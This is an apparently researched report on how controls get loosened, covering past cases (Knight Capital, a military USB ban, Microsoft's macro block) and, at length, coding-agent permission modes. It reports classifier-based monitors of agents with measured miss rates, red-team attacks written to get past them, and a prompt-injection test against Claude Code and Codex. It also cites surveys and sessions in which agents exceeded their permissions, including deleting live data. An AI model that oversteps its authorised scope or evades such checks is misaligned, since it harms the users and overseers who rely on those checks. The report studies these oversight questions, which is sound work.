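Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Once the trouble started, employees tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

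| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block mistaken and duplicate orders | Checks earlier in the process, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Stop trading at a firm-wide capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, with no automatic link to the router |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that mostly listed existing controls and didn't consider a router malfunction |
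| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, worded that way by mistake |

The $2 million limit was the most striking failure. Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount, but the limit had no effect unless somebody noticed the breach and intervened. The monitoring program didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so the person nominally supervising the router had little chance of stopping it in time.

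Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The error came from Knight's own router, and no client with naked access was involved. While the SEC was drafting the rule, some firms argued that it should cover only naked access because other arrangements were less risky. The SEC insisted on covering brokers' own trading too, and Knight's error showed that it was right to. The rule achieved little at Knight because the firm complied with it mainly on paper.

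The SEC fined Knight $12 million and ordered it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It was the first penalty under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The agency didn't take away Knight's market access or require people to approve its orders. Shareholders suffered more than the fine suggests. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and that its rival Getco helped rescue the company and later merged with it.

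### The US military's ban on USB drives

The SEC consulted the industry for most of a year before it ended unfiltered market access, while the US military banned USB drives with a single message.

In November 2008 a malicious program called agent.btz was spreading across Defense Department computers by copying itself onto thumb drives, which then infected other computers. On November 14 Strategic Command suspended the use of removable storage across the armed services, according to Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008). *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* (Shachtman, 2008) reported that the ban covered both secret and unclassified networks and included CDs and memory cards. The Army added external hard drives and digital cameras to the ban.

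Employers that banned personal phones often struggled to enforce the ban. The Pentagon had more control over flash drives because it owned many of them and could order people to hand them over. Baldor (2008) reported in *Pentagon bans computer flash drives* that the Pentagon was collecting the drives it had issued and telling staff they might never get them back.

Officials wouldn't publicly confirm the flash memory ban at first, but *Flash memory ban explained*, from RAF Lakenheath, a US Air Force base in England, named agent.btz as the reason. In 2010 the Department of Defense confirmed that a flash drive had caused the 2008 breach, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*.

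The danger was publicly known well before the ban. According to eWeek's *Symantec Sees Rise in USB-Based Malware*, the security company Symantec found that malicious programs spread most often in the second half of 2007 by copying themselves to removable media. The military imposed the ban only after such a program had reached its own networks.

Infopackets' *Worm Attack Causes Army To Ban USB Drives* reports that troops in the field used the drives to carry data because network connections there were often slow or unreliable. They had no good substitute, so the ban was harder on them than on office staff, who could usually send a file over the network.

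That may be why the ban didn't last in full. In February 2010, after 15 months, Strategic Command allowed flash drives again "under specific circumstances" (Garamone, 2010, *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans*). Each service could decide when its networks were ready. The Army kept its ban for the time being because it wanted to be sure that people would use only drives the government had approved and bought, and that its networks had the right settings, according to the U.S. Army's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now*. Under those terms, official drives would return with added conditions, but employees' own drives would stay banned.

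Another restriction followed after Chelsea Manning, an Army private, copied files from the secret network to a CD labeled as Lady Gaga's music and gave them to WikiLeaks. On November 28, 2010, the Pentagon ordered that classified computers be blocked from writing to removable media, eWeek reported, and called this a "temporary technical solution". The order was meant to stop leaks. Approved drives would have helped against the malware that prompted the 2008 ban, but they would have done little to prevent leaks, because a trusted drive can carry stolen files as easily as any other.

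### Microsoft's block on macros from the internet

A macro might combine figures from ten spreadsheets into one report, which saves an accountant an afternoon. But a macro can also download and run other programs, so opening a stranger's invoice can infect a computer. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread around the world in a Word document. When someone opened the document, its macro emailed copies to the first 50 contacts in that person's address book.

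For most of the next two decades, Office warned users when a document contained macros and let them decide whether to run the macros. In later versions, this took one click on a yellow bar marked "Enable Content". Attackers wrote documents that told people to click it, for example to display a supposedly protected invoice. Users decided whether to approve a program without seeing what it would do, as they do when a coding agent asks to run a script.

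In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but it protected only the organizations that switched it on. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block these macros by default in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio on Windows.

The block relies on a hidden label that Windows attaches to downloaded files and email attachments. If a file has the label, Office blocks its macros and no longer offers a button to enable them. A user who needs the macro has to open the file's properties in Windows and remove the label. Administrators can exempt trusted folders and macros with a trusted digital signature. Macros that staff write and use on their own computers still work.

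Microsoft began introducing the macro block in April 2022 and withdrew it in early July, citing user feedback. Security specialists objected, and some administrators complained that they had not been properly notified. Microsoft said the withdrawal was temporary, rewrote its instructions and resumed the block later that month.

Microsoft could make this change because it controlled the default settings on customers' computers, much as Google could change the rules for every app that read Gmail. The block is weaker than the SEC's rule because a company's administrators can switch it off. Most people lost nothing, since they had no reason to run a macro from a stranger. The change mainly inconvenienced businesses that exchange macro files with customers and suppliers, especially small ones with no IT staff to set up exemptions.

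That makes the delay harder to excuse. Microsoft acted almost 23 years after Melissa, by far the longest wait of the three cases. It probably waited so long largely because its business customers relied heavily on macros, and many of them would have blamed Microsoft for a broken spreadsheet but an attacker for an infection.

In the best-known measurement of the effect, Proofpoint, which filters email for malicious attachments, reported in July 2022 that attackers' use of attachments with macros had fallen by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Their use of alternatives such as disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175% over the same period. Disk images appealed to attackers because Windows didn't always pass the warning label on to the files inside, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in November 2022.

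Much of the fall came before the block had reached most users. Attackers seem to have started changing their methods when Microsoft announced its plans, which included a separate restriction on an older type of Excel macro. Proofpoint's figures measure what attackers sent, not how many computers they infected. The block made one easy and reliable method much less useful, but at least some attackers switched to another.

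## Coding agents: from approving each command to automatic checks

Programmers who work with AI agents may see a prompt much like Microsoft's "Enable Content" button dozens of times a day. The companies that sell the agents have begun to remove this prompt too, but they let a second AI model make most of the decisions instead of blocking the actions.

Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it prompted new users for approval before most of these actions. By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started with automatic checks in place of these prompts. This is the best-measured increase in agent autonomy so far, though Anthropic, which sells the product, produced most of the measurements.

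### The settings programmers can choose

Claude Code offers five basic arrangements, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes along with some variations.

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking | What decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Read files | The programmer, one action at a time |
| Standing rules | Whatever the rules allow | Rules the programmer or employer wrote beforehand |
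| Sandbox | Run commands inside a closed environment | The limits of that environment |
| Automatic check ("auto mode") | Whatever passes the check | A second AI model |
| Checks off ("bypass permissions") | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

Programmers can combine a sandbox with the other settings. A company can write rules that forbid certain actions even when a programmer has switched the checks off. Anthropic recommends switching the checks off only inside an isolated environment.

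Manual approval takes constant attention, and someone has to reconfigure a sandbox whenever the agent needs to do something new. Standing rules are convenient but easy to make too broad, for example by allowing every Python script.

The automatic check is meant to avoid these costs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes roughly this sequence:

1. The agent reads files and edits the project it is working on without a review, since the programmer can inspect and undo those edits later.
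2. Before a riskier action, such as most commands, a second model called the *classifier* compares the action with what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user.

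Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (unused copies of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block the deletion, because the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

### How much autonomy programmers gave

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

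Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised agents, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It therefore advised policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The rise may partly reflect who keeps using the product. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked working with an agent from the start, while more cautious people may have stopped earlier.

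The interruptions also had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, likewise found that 65% stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions described in *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), users corrected the agent, interrupted it or reported a failure in 44% of turns. Programmers do supervise the work, but a person who watches for bad code may not notice a dangerous command, and the command may finish before anyone can stop it.

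Anthropic also argued that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. For comparison, Anthropic cited an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

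Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with METR is loose. The five-hour figure is how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and METR's tests have no real-world consequences. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the failures do, which is why ExxonMobil gave its drilling-data agent less autonomy than it could handle. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make a similar argument about unused capability, but both companies, like Anthropic, sell AI. The study is good evidence that permissions can loosen without a better model, but weaker evidence that they should.

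By the summer, many users had loosened the approval requirements themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, a pace that can't continue for long. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with the checks off. Anthropic didn't report how many of those sessions ran in an isolated environment, where turning off the checks would be reasonable.

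These settings seem to conflict with what programmers say they would allow. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never give an agent administrator rights, and even more ruled out access to sensitive data. Yet a rule that lets an agent run any script can expose every file the programmer can open. The survey covered a different group of programmers, so there may be no contradiction, but some programmers have probably granted more access than they realize.

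### What people catch when they approve each action

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so Anthropic compared this rate with how users respond to the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read some of what the agent shows them.

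The comparison between plans and permission prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. A user who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to change, so many of those rejections are probably requests for edits. Plans are also written for people to read, while a permission prompt may show a line of code that takes some effort to understand.

Anthropic's experiment tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands. It published the totals and two of the other figures below, and the rest are calculated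 by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

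The experiment also measured approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue clearly mattered, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Perhaps they didn't read the prompts, didn't understand them or didn't care.

The participants had little reason to check commands carefully, since the code wasn't theirs, a mistake wouldn't hurt them, and they were presumably trying to finish the job. A programmer whose employer's customer database is at stake may be more careful. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try to do well, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was changing the default.

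People were much more alert in the independent experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people with no software background to supervise 18 simulated actions involving email, money and personal files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second had a model review each action first, and a third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

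The group with standing rules did worst. From the published counts, it let through about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 40% for people who approved each action and 46% for those helped by a model, so the finding that people approved most of the overreach applies only to this group. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then approved the actions when the agent asked. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time.

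People who approved actions one by one stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions in Yan's experiment and 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The most likely reason for the difference is that seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt among many harmless ones. The share of bad actions in real work is closer to that in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's study also doesn't settle how well automatic checks work, because its reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants to decide.

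Surveys suggest that knowing the risks and being careful in general don't do much to stop developers from approving agents' actions without looking closely. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were *more* likely to approve without a close look (70%, against 43% of those who didn't). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

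These habits are self-reported by a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and approving a familiar request without close review can be sensible. Still, 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files this way. Programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues reported being more selective, with 76.6% saying they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But one of the study's interviewees said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

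### What the automatic check misses

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it published the automatic check's error rates on three tests. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic called "the honest number", is the most relevant figure for everyday use. It is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed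 to the action. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

By August, Anthropic had strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that wrote attacks to get past it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

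Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different kinds of tasks in the two modes. An AI model also graded the sessions.

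### How the check became the default

Auto mode went from preview to default in under five months:

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March | Preview for customers on the Team plan |
| May | Available on Pro, a plan for individuals |
| Early June | Optional for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on individual and Team plans |
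| Between late September and November 12 | Default for interactive sessions on every plan, including Enterprise |

In August Anthropic said it would give Enterprise administrators time to review the change and planned to make it "in the coming month". Anthropic's documentation still listed manual approval as the Enterprise default in late September, so the change took longer than planned. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on November 12, gives auto mode as the starting setting on every plan. Anthropic's documentation from late November confirms this for customers with a recent version, on all plans and cloud providers.

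So by December, a programmer at a large company would normally start in auto mode unless someone had chosen otherwise. The two main exceptions, which still start with manual approval, are organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and sessions that a program launches with no person present. In those unattended sessions, the agent can't take an action that needs approval unless somebody has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can also set a different default or disable auto mode. Without figures on how many have done so, we can treat the Enterprise default as evidence of what Anthropic considers acceptable for large companies, but only as indirect evidence of what those companies allow.

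Some customers had already wanted automatic checks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks entirely. One engineer had therefore begun building a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the prompts, because frequent stops make it harder to show customers that its models can work for hours. It says that auto mode's users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first.

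Other companies made the same change. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a classifier called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. It can read a script before deciding whether to let the agent run it. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the product, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures measure convenience, and Gomes and McPeak don't report how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions.

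OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic check, called Auto-review, and a Full Access setting. The only direct comparison with Claude Code is a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company put instructions meant to hijack the agent into material the agent would read, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
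| Claude Code, auto mode | None |
| Claude Code, checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

In Codex, the check prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In Claude Code, the models resisted nearly every attack without the check, so there were almost none left for it to prevent. The test therefore shows more about the models than about the two companies' checks. It also left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser tools. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that might do better.

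### A loosening, a tightening or both

Replacing a person's approval with an automatic check loosens control over an agent by definition. On Gartner's scale, Claude Code's default moved from level 3 (act with approval) to level 4 (act autonomously). Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also prompts Claude to keep going without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In February, the company had called such stops an important kind of oversight.

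In practice, the effect depends on how someone worked before.

| Previous habit | Effect of auto mode |
|---|---|
| Read every request carefully | Looser: the classifier misses some actions that this person would have stopped |
| Approved almost everything | Fewer prompts, but probably more dangerous actions blocked |
| Wrote broad standing rules | Tighter: auto mode suspends those rules, so the classifier reviews the commands |
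| Switched the checks off | Tighter: the classifier can now block actions |

The last two groups were large by the summer, but the new default doesn't automatically apply to them, because anyone who had already chosen another default keeps it unless they accept an invitation to switch. The people whom auto mode would restrict most can therefore decline it, while users who had left the settings alone moved to it automatically.

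A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less damage either, because an agent that runs for longer has more chances to do harm. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. At those rates, total damage would be the same if agents in auto mode attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands (86.4 ÷ 11 ≈ 7.9). If people let through 40%, as in Yan's experiment, and the classifier missed 17%, as in Anthropic's March test, 2.4 times as many attempts would cancel out the benefit. These rates come from different tests, so the results are rough, but they show how much the break-even point depends on which measurement of human attention is more accurate.

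A flaw in a shared classifier could affect every customer at once, as Microsoft's stolen signing key did, whereas one programmer approving a bad command doesn't affect the others. Central control would also make a reversal easy, because Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers. New sessions would then start with manual approval.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing or a way to undo its actions. An automatic check provides some of those limits, but visibility is mostly up to the customer, and only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

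The customers Vorwerck interviewed, all enthusiasts whom Anthropic chose to feature, still make exceptions. An engineer at Gusto, which sells payroll software, checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all of his own code and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., but he goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf.

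## Agents across the business: what organizations say they allow in 2026

Anthropic's software records whether a programmer approved a request, but the public evidence on agents that answer customers, pay invoices or manage servers consists mostly of surveys. Companies with something to sell paid for nearly all of these surveys. Much of the apparent conflict between the results comes from differences in the survey questions.

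### The 70% that dropped an approval

Illumio, which sells software that limits which parts of a network can connect to one another, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said AI now makes decisions and takes actions at their organizations that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported the results on October 22, so "a year earlier" probably means some time in 2025.

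The figure includes any company that made a change, even a single small one. A company that used to have an employee confirm every password reset and now lets software do it counts the same as one that lets an agent run its servers.

Fewer respondents accepted specific actions. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that 32% were comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review, 29% letting it deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% letting it grant or revoke access permissions. But managers can be comfortable with actions their companies don't allow, so a better guide to practice is how many permitted autonomous AI actions in production, meaning the live systems that staff and customers rely on. Of all respondents, 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before, and 47% of that group permitted such actions.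 That is at least 26% of everyone surveyed, since some of the other 44% may permit them too.

Oversight has not kept up with deployment. While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that organizations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio profits when customers set limits sooner, but his account fits what happened with early cloud customers, who were also slow to remove excess permissions.

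### Having agents, letting them act and leaving them unchecked

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) probably counts any company with at least one active agent, and the definition of an agent can be broad. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), for example, counted Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, as an autonomous agent. In HFS Research's *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a survey of 505 decision-makers at very large companies, 29% said their most advanced agent carries out a single task, such as generating a report or sending a reminder. Another 31% said theirs handles several steps, such as processing an invoice and passing it on for approval.

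Some of the totals are also questionable. Baron (2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance in January. In that survey, 18% reported no use of agents, but only 15% said they had no agents in production. A company without agents can't run them in production, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The gap is about seven people, who may have misread a question.

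Fewer organizations let agents make changes. In Netskope (2026), 53% of respondents said agents could write to collaboration tools, the most common answer of those Netskope highlighted. An agent with write access may still need a person to approve each action.

Answers vary most on questions about whether agents may act unchecked. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) reports that 13% of organizations were building only autonomous agents, 23% only agents that people supervise, and 64% both, so 77% were building at least some autonomous agents. But the press release, Dynatrace (2026), states that "only 13% of organizations use fully autonomous agents", which omits the 64% and understates the total about sixfold. About half of the projects were still at the pilot stage or earlier, so the share of organizations with autonomous agents in use must lie between 13% and 77%.

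Darktrace asked security professionals what AI is allowed to do in their operations centers, where staff watch for attacks. Only 14% said it is allowed to act independently, including taking some steps to fix a problem.

| What respondents reported | Share | Survey | Who paid, and what it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use some kind of AI agent | 82% | Baron | Aembit: access controls for agents |
| Are building at least some autonomous agents | 77% | Dynatrace | Dynatrace: monitoring software |
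| Let AI do something that needed approval a year ago | 70% | Zorz | Illumio: network controls |
| Let agents write to collaboration tools | 53% | Netskope | Netskope: cloud security |
| Are comfortable with AI deploying code unsupervised | 29% | Lagonsin | Illumio: network controls |
| Let AI act alone in security operations | 14% | Darktrace | Darktrace: AI security software |
| Are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data | 12% | HFS Research | Infosys, a partner in the study: IT services |

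A single company could belong in every row. The sponsors' interests probably raise the figures in the upper rows, since a firm that sells controls for agents benefits if customers believe that agents are everywhere and poorly supervised. The choice of whom to survey can also raise the figures. Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, supported a study of 804 executives. The study can't show how common agents are, because all of the executives already had agents operating in their systems, according to AAP.

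### What agents can reach

Companies are more confident about their agents' access than their practices justify. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders with Cequence, which sells security for applications and the interfaces that connect them. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that 94% were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% applied least privilege. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. At least 61% of these organizations were therefore confident about their agents' access while giving them broad permissions.

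Baron found nearly the opposite, with 74% of professionals agreeing with the statement that agents often receive more access than they need. EMA asked leaders about their own agents, while Baron asked about agents in general, and people more readily admit that a problem is common than that they have it themselves.

Other answers in Baron's survey suggest how the excess arises. In 43% of organizations, some agents use a shared account, and in 31% some work under an employee's identity. An agent that logs in as the finance manager can open whatever the finance manager can, even if its only job is to chase late invoices. It also leaves a confusing record, and 68% of respondents couldn't very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. That fits with Illumio's 49% on auditing and with EMA's finding, in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, that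 46% couldn't easily reconstruct what a given agent had done over the past 30 days.

Most organizations let agents use sensitive data, but under rules. In the HFS survey, 53% allowed it for defined uses, 26% allowed limited access with strict oversight, and 12% were comfortable with broad access. Only 8% actively restricted it. Comfort with broad access was far more common among the companies HFS rated most advanced (59%) than among beginners (7%). This is weak evidence that experience builds trust, because the top group contained only about 30 companies and HFS describes that group partly by its comfort with autonomous decisions, which makes the comparison somewhat circular.

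Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report. That is by far the largest sample of the surveys here, but the report is less useful for measuring permissions. Only 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need human approval. Some of the other 79% may not need one, for example if their only agent summarizes meetings.

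Agents also go beyond what their owners intended. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in late 2025. Of these, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said agents never did. The head of Zenity, which paid for the survey and sells security for agents, described such violations as routine at "9 in 10" organizations. That figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", possibly including people who didn't know.

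EMA found that 65% of organizations had seen an AI agent act outside its intended scope, as Mascellino (2026) reported in September in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. TechFinitive and SecureWorld both write that "of those", 29% suffered measurable harm and 36% had a near miss. Since 29 and 36 add up to 65, these are almost certainly shares of all the organizations, which would mean that nearly half of those with an out-of-scope action suffered harm. When an agent does something its owner never meant to allow, the software settings were usually looser than the policy, so surveys of policies will understate what agents can do.

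### How far agents run before a person steps in

People who build agents describe much tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 systems in production or a pilot. Of the 60 practitioners who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

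Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It handles each step on its own but can't choose a different goal. Another investigates faults in live systems, which it can't change, and writes a bug report for an engineer. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automatic tests.

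The teams set these limits mostly because the agents made mistakes. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, including reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Security staff held back colleagues who wanted phones and cloud computing, but many of the limits on agents come from people who want the agents to succeed. Those people may loosen the limits themselves if agents become more reliable. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could also last as a deliberate design choice.

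The number of steps an agent may take is a rough measure of autonomy, because one step can send $10,000 to the wrong account and an agent may stop after six steps because it has finished its task. With 60 answers, the 68% could easily be off by 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and their own networks, and they don't present the results as firm estimates of how common each practice is. Companies that sell agents, including Amazon and Google, supported the research with gifts, though a finding that organizations limit agents tightly does little to help those companies' sales.

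The study ended in November 2025, roughly when the year covered by Illumio's question began. Organizations may well have given agents little autonomy in 2025 and more by autumn 2026.

*READY or Not*, a paper from September 2026, suggests that companies can't tell how much supervision an agent needs from its test scores alone. The paper tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from a clinical audit. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, which is modest for medical work, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A hospital that picked the more accurate agent would have needed about a third more human review.

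Other surveys also report that human checking is common. Baron found that 53% of organizations require human approval or review for high-impact actions, and 59% restrict such actions by policy. Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, but elsewhere the same report describes this as more than two-thirds of respondents having people validate decisions, which is a different measure. Only 47% listed human review of outputs as a way they check agents. The 69% figure is therefore weak evidence that people check most of what agents do.

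Approval may also stop less than it seems to, as the experiment by Yan showed.

In a survey by Apono, which sells access controls, 98% of respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced the projects' scope (TechIntelPro, *Apono 2026 Report*, 2026). *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the sample as 250 senior security professionals, surveyed in December 2025. The 98% is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because a company counted if it had added one review step, just as one dropped approval was enough in Illumio's survey. A company that added a check on payments and removed one on password resets would count in both Apono's 98% and Illumio's 70%.

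### Differences by task, industry and reversibility

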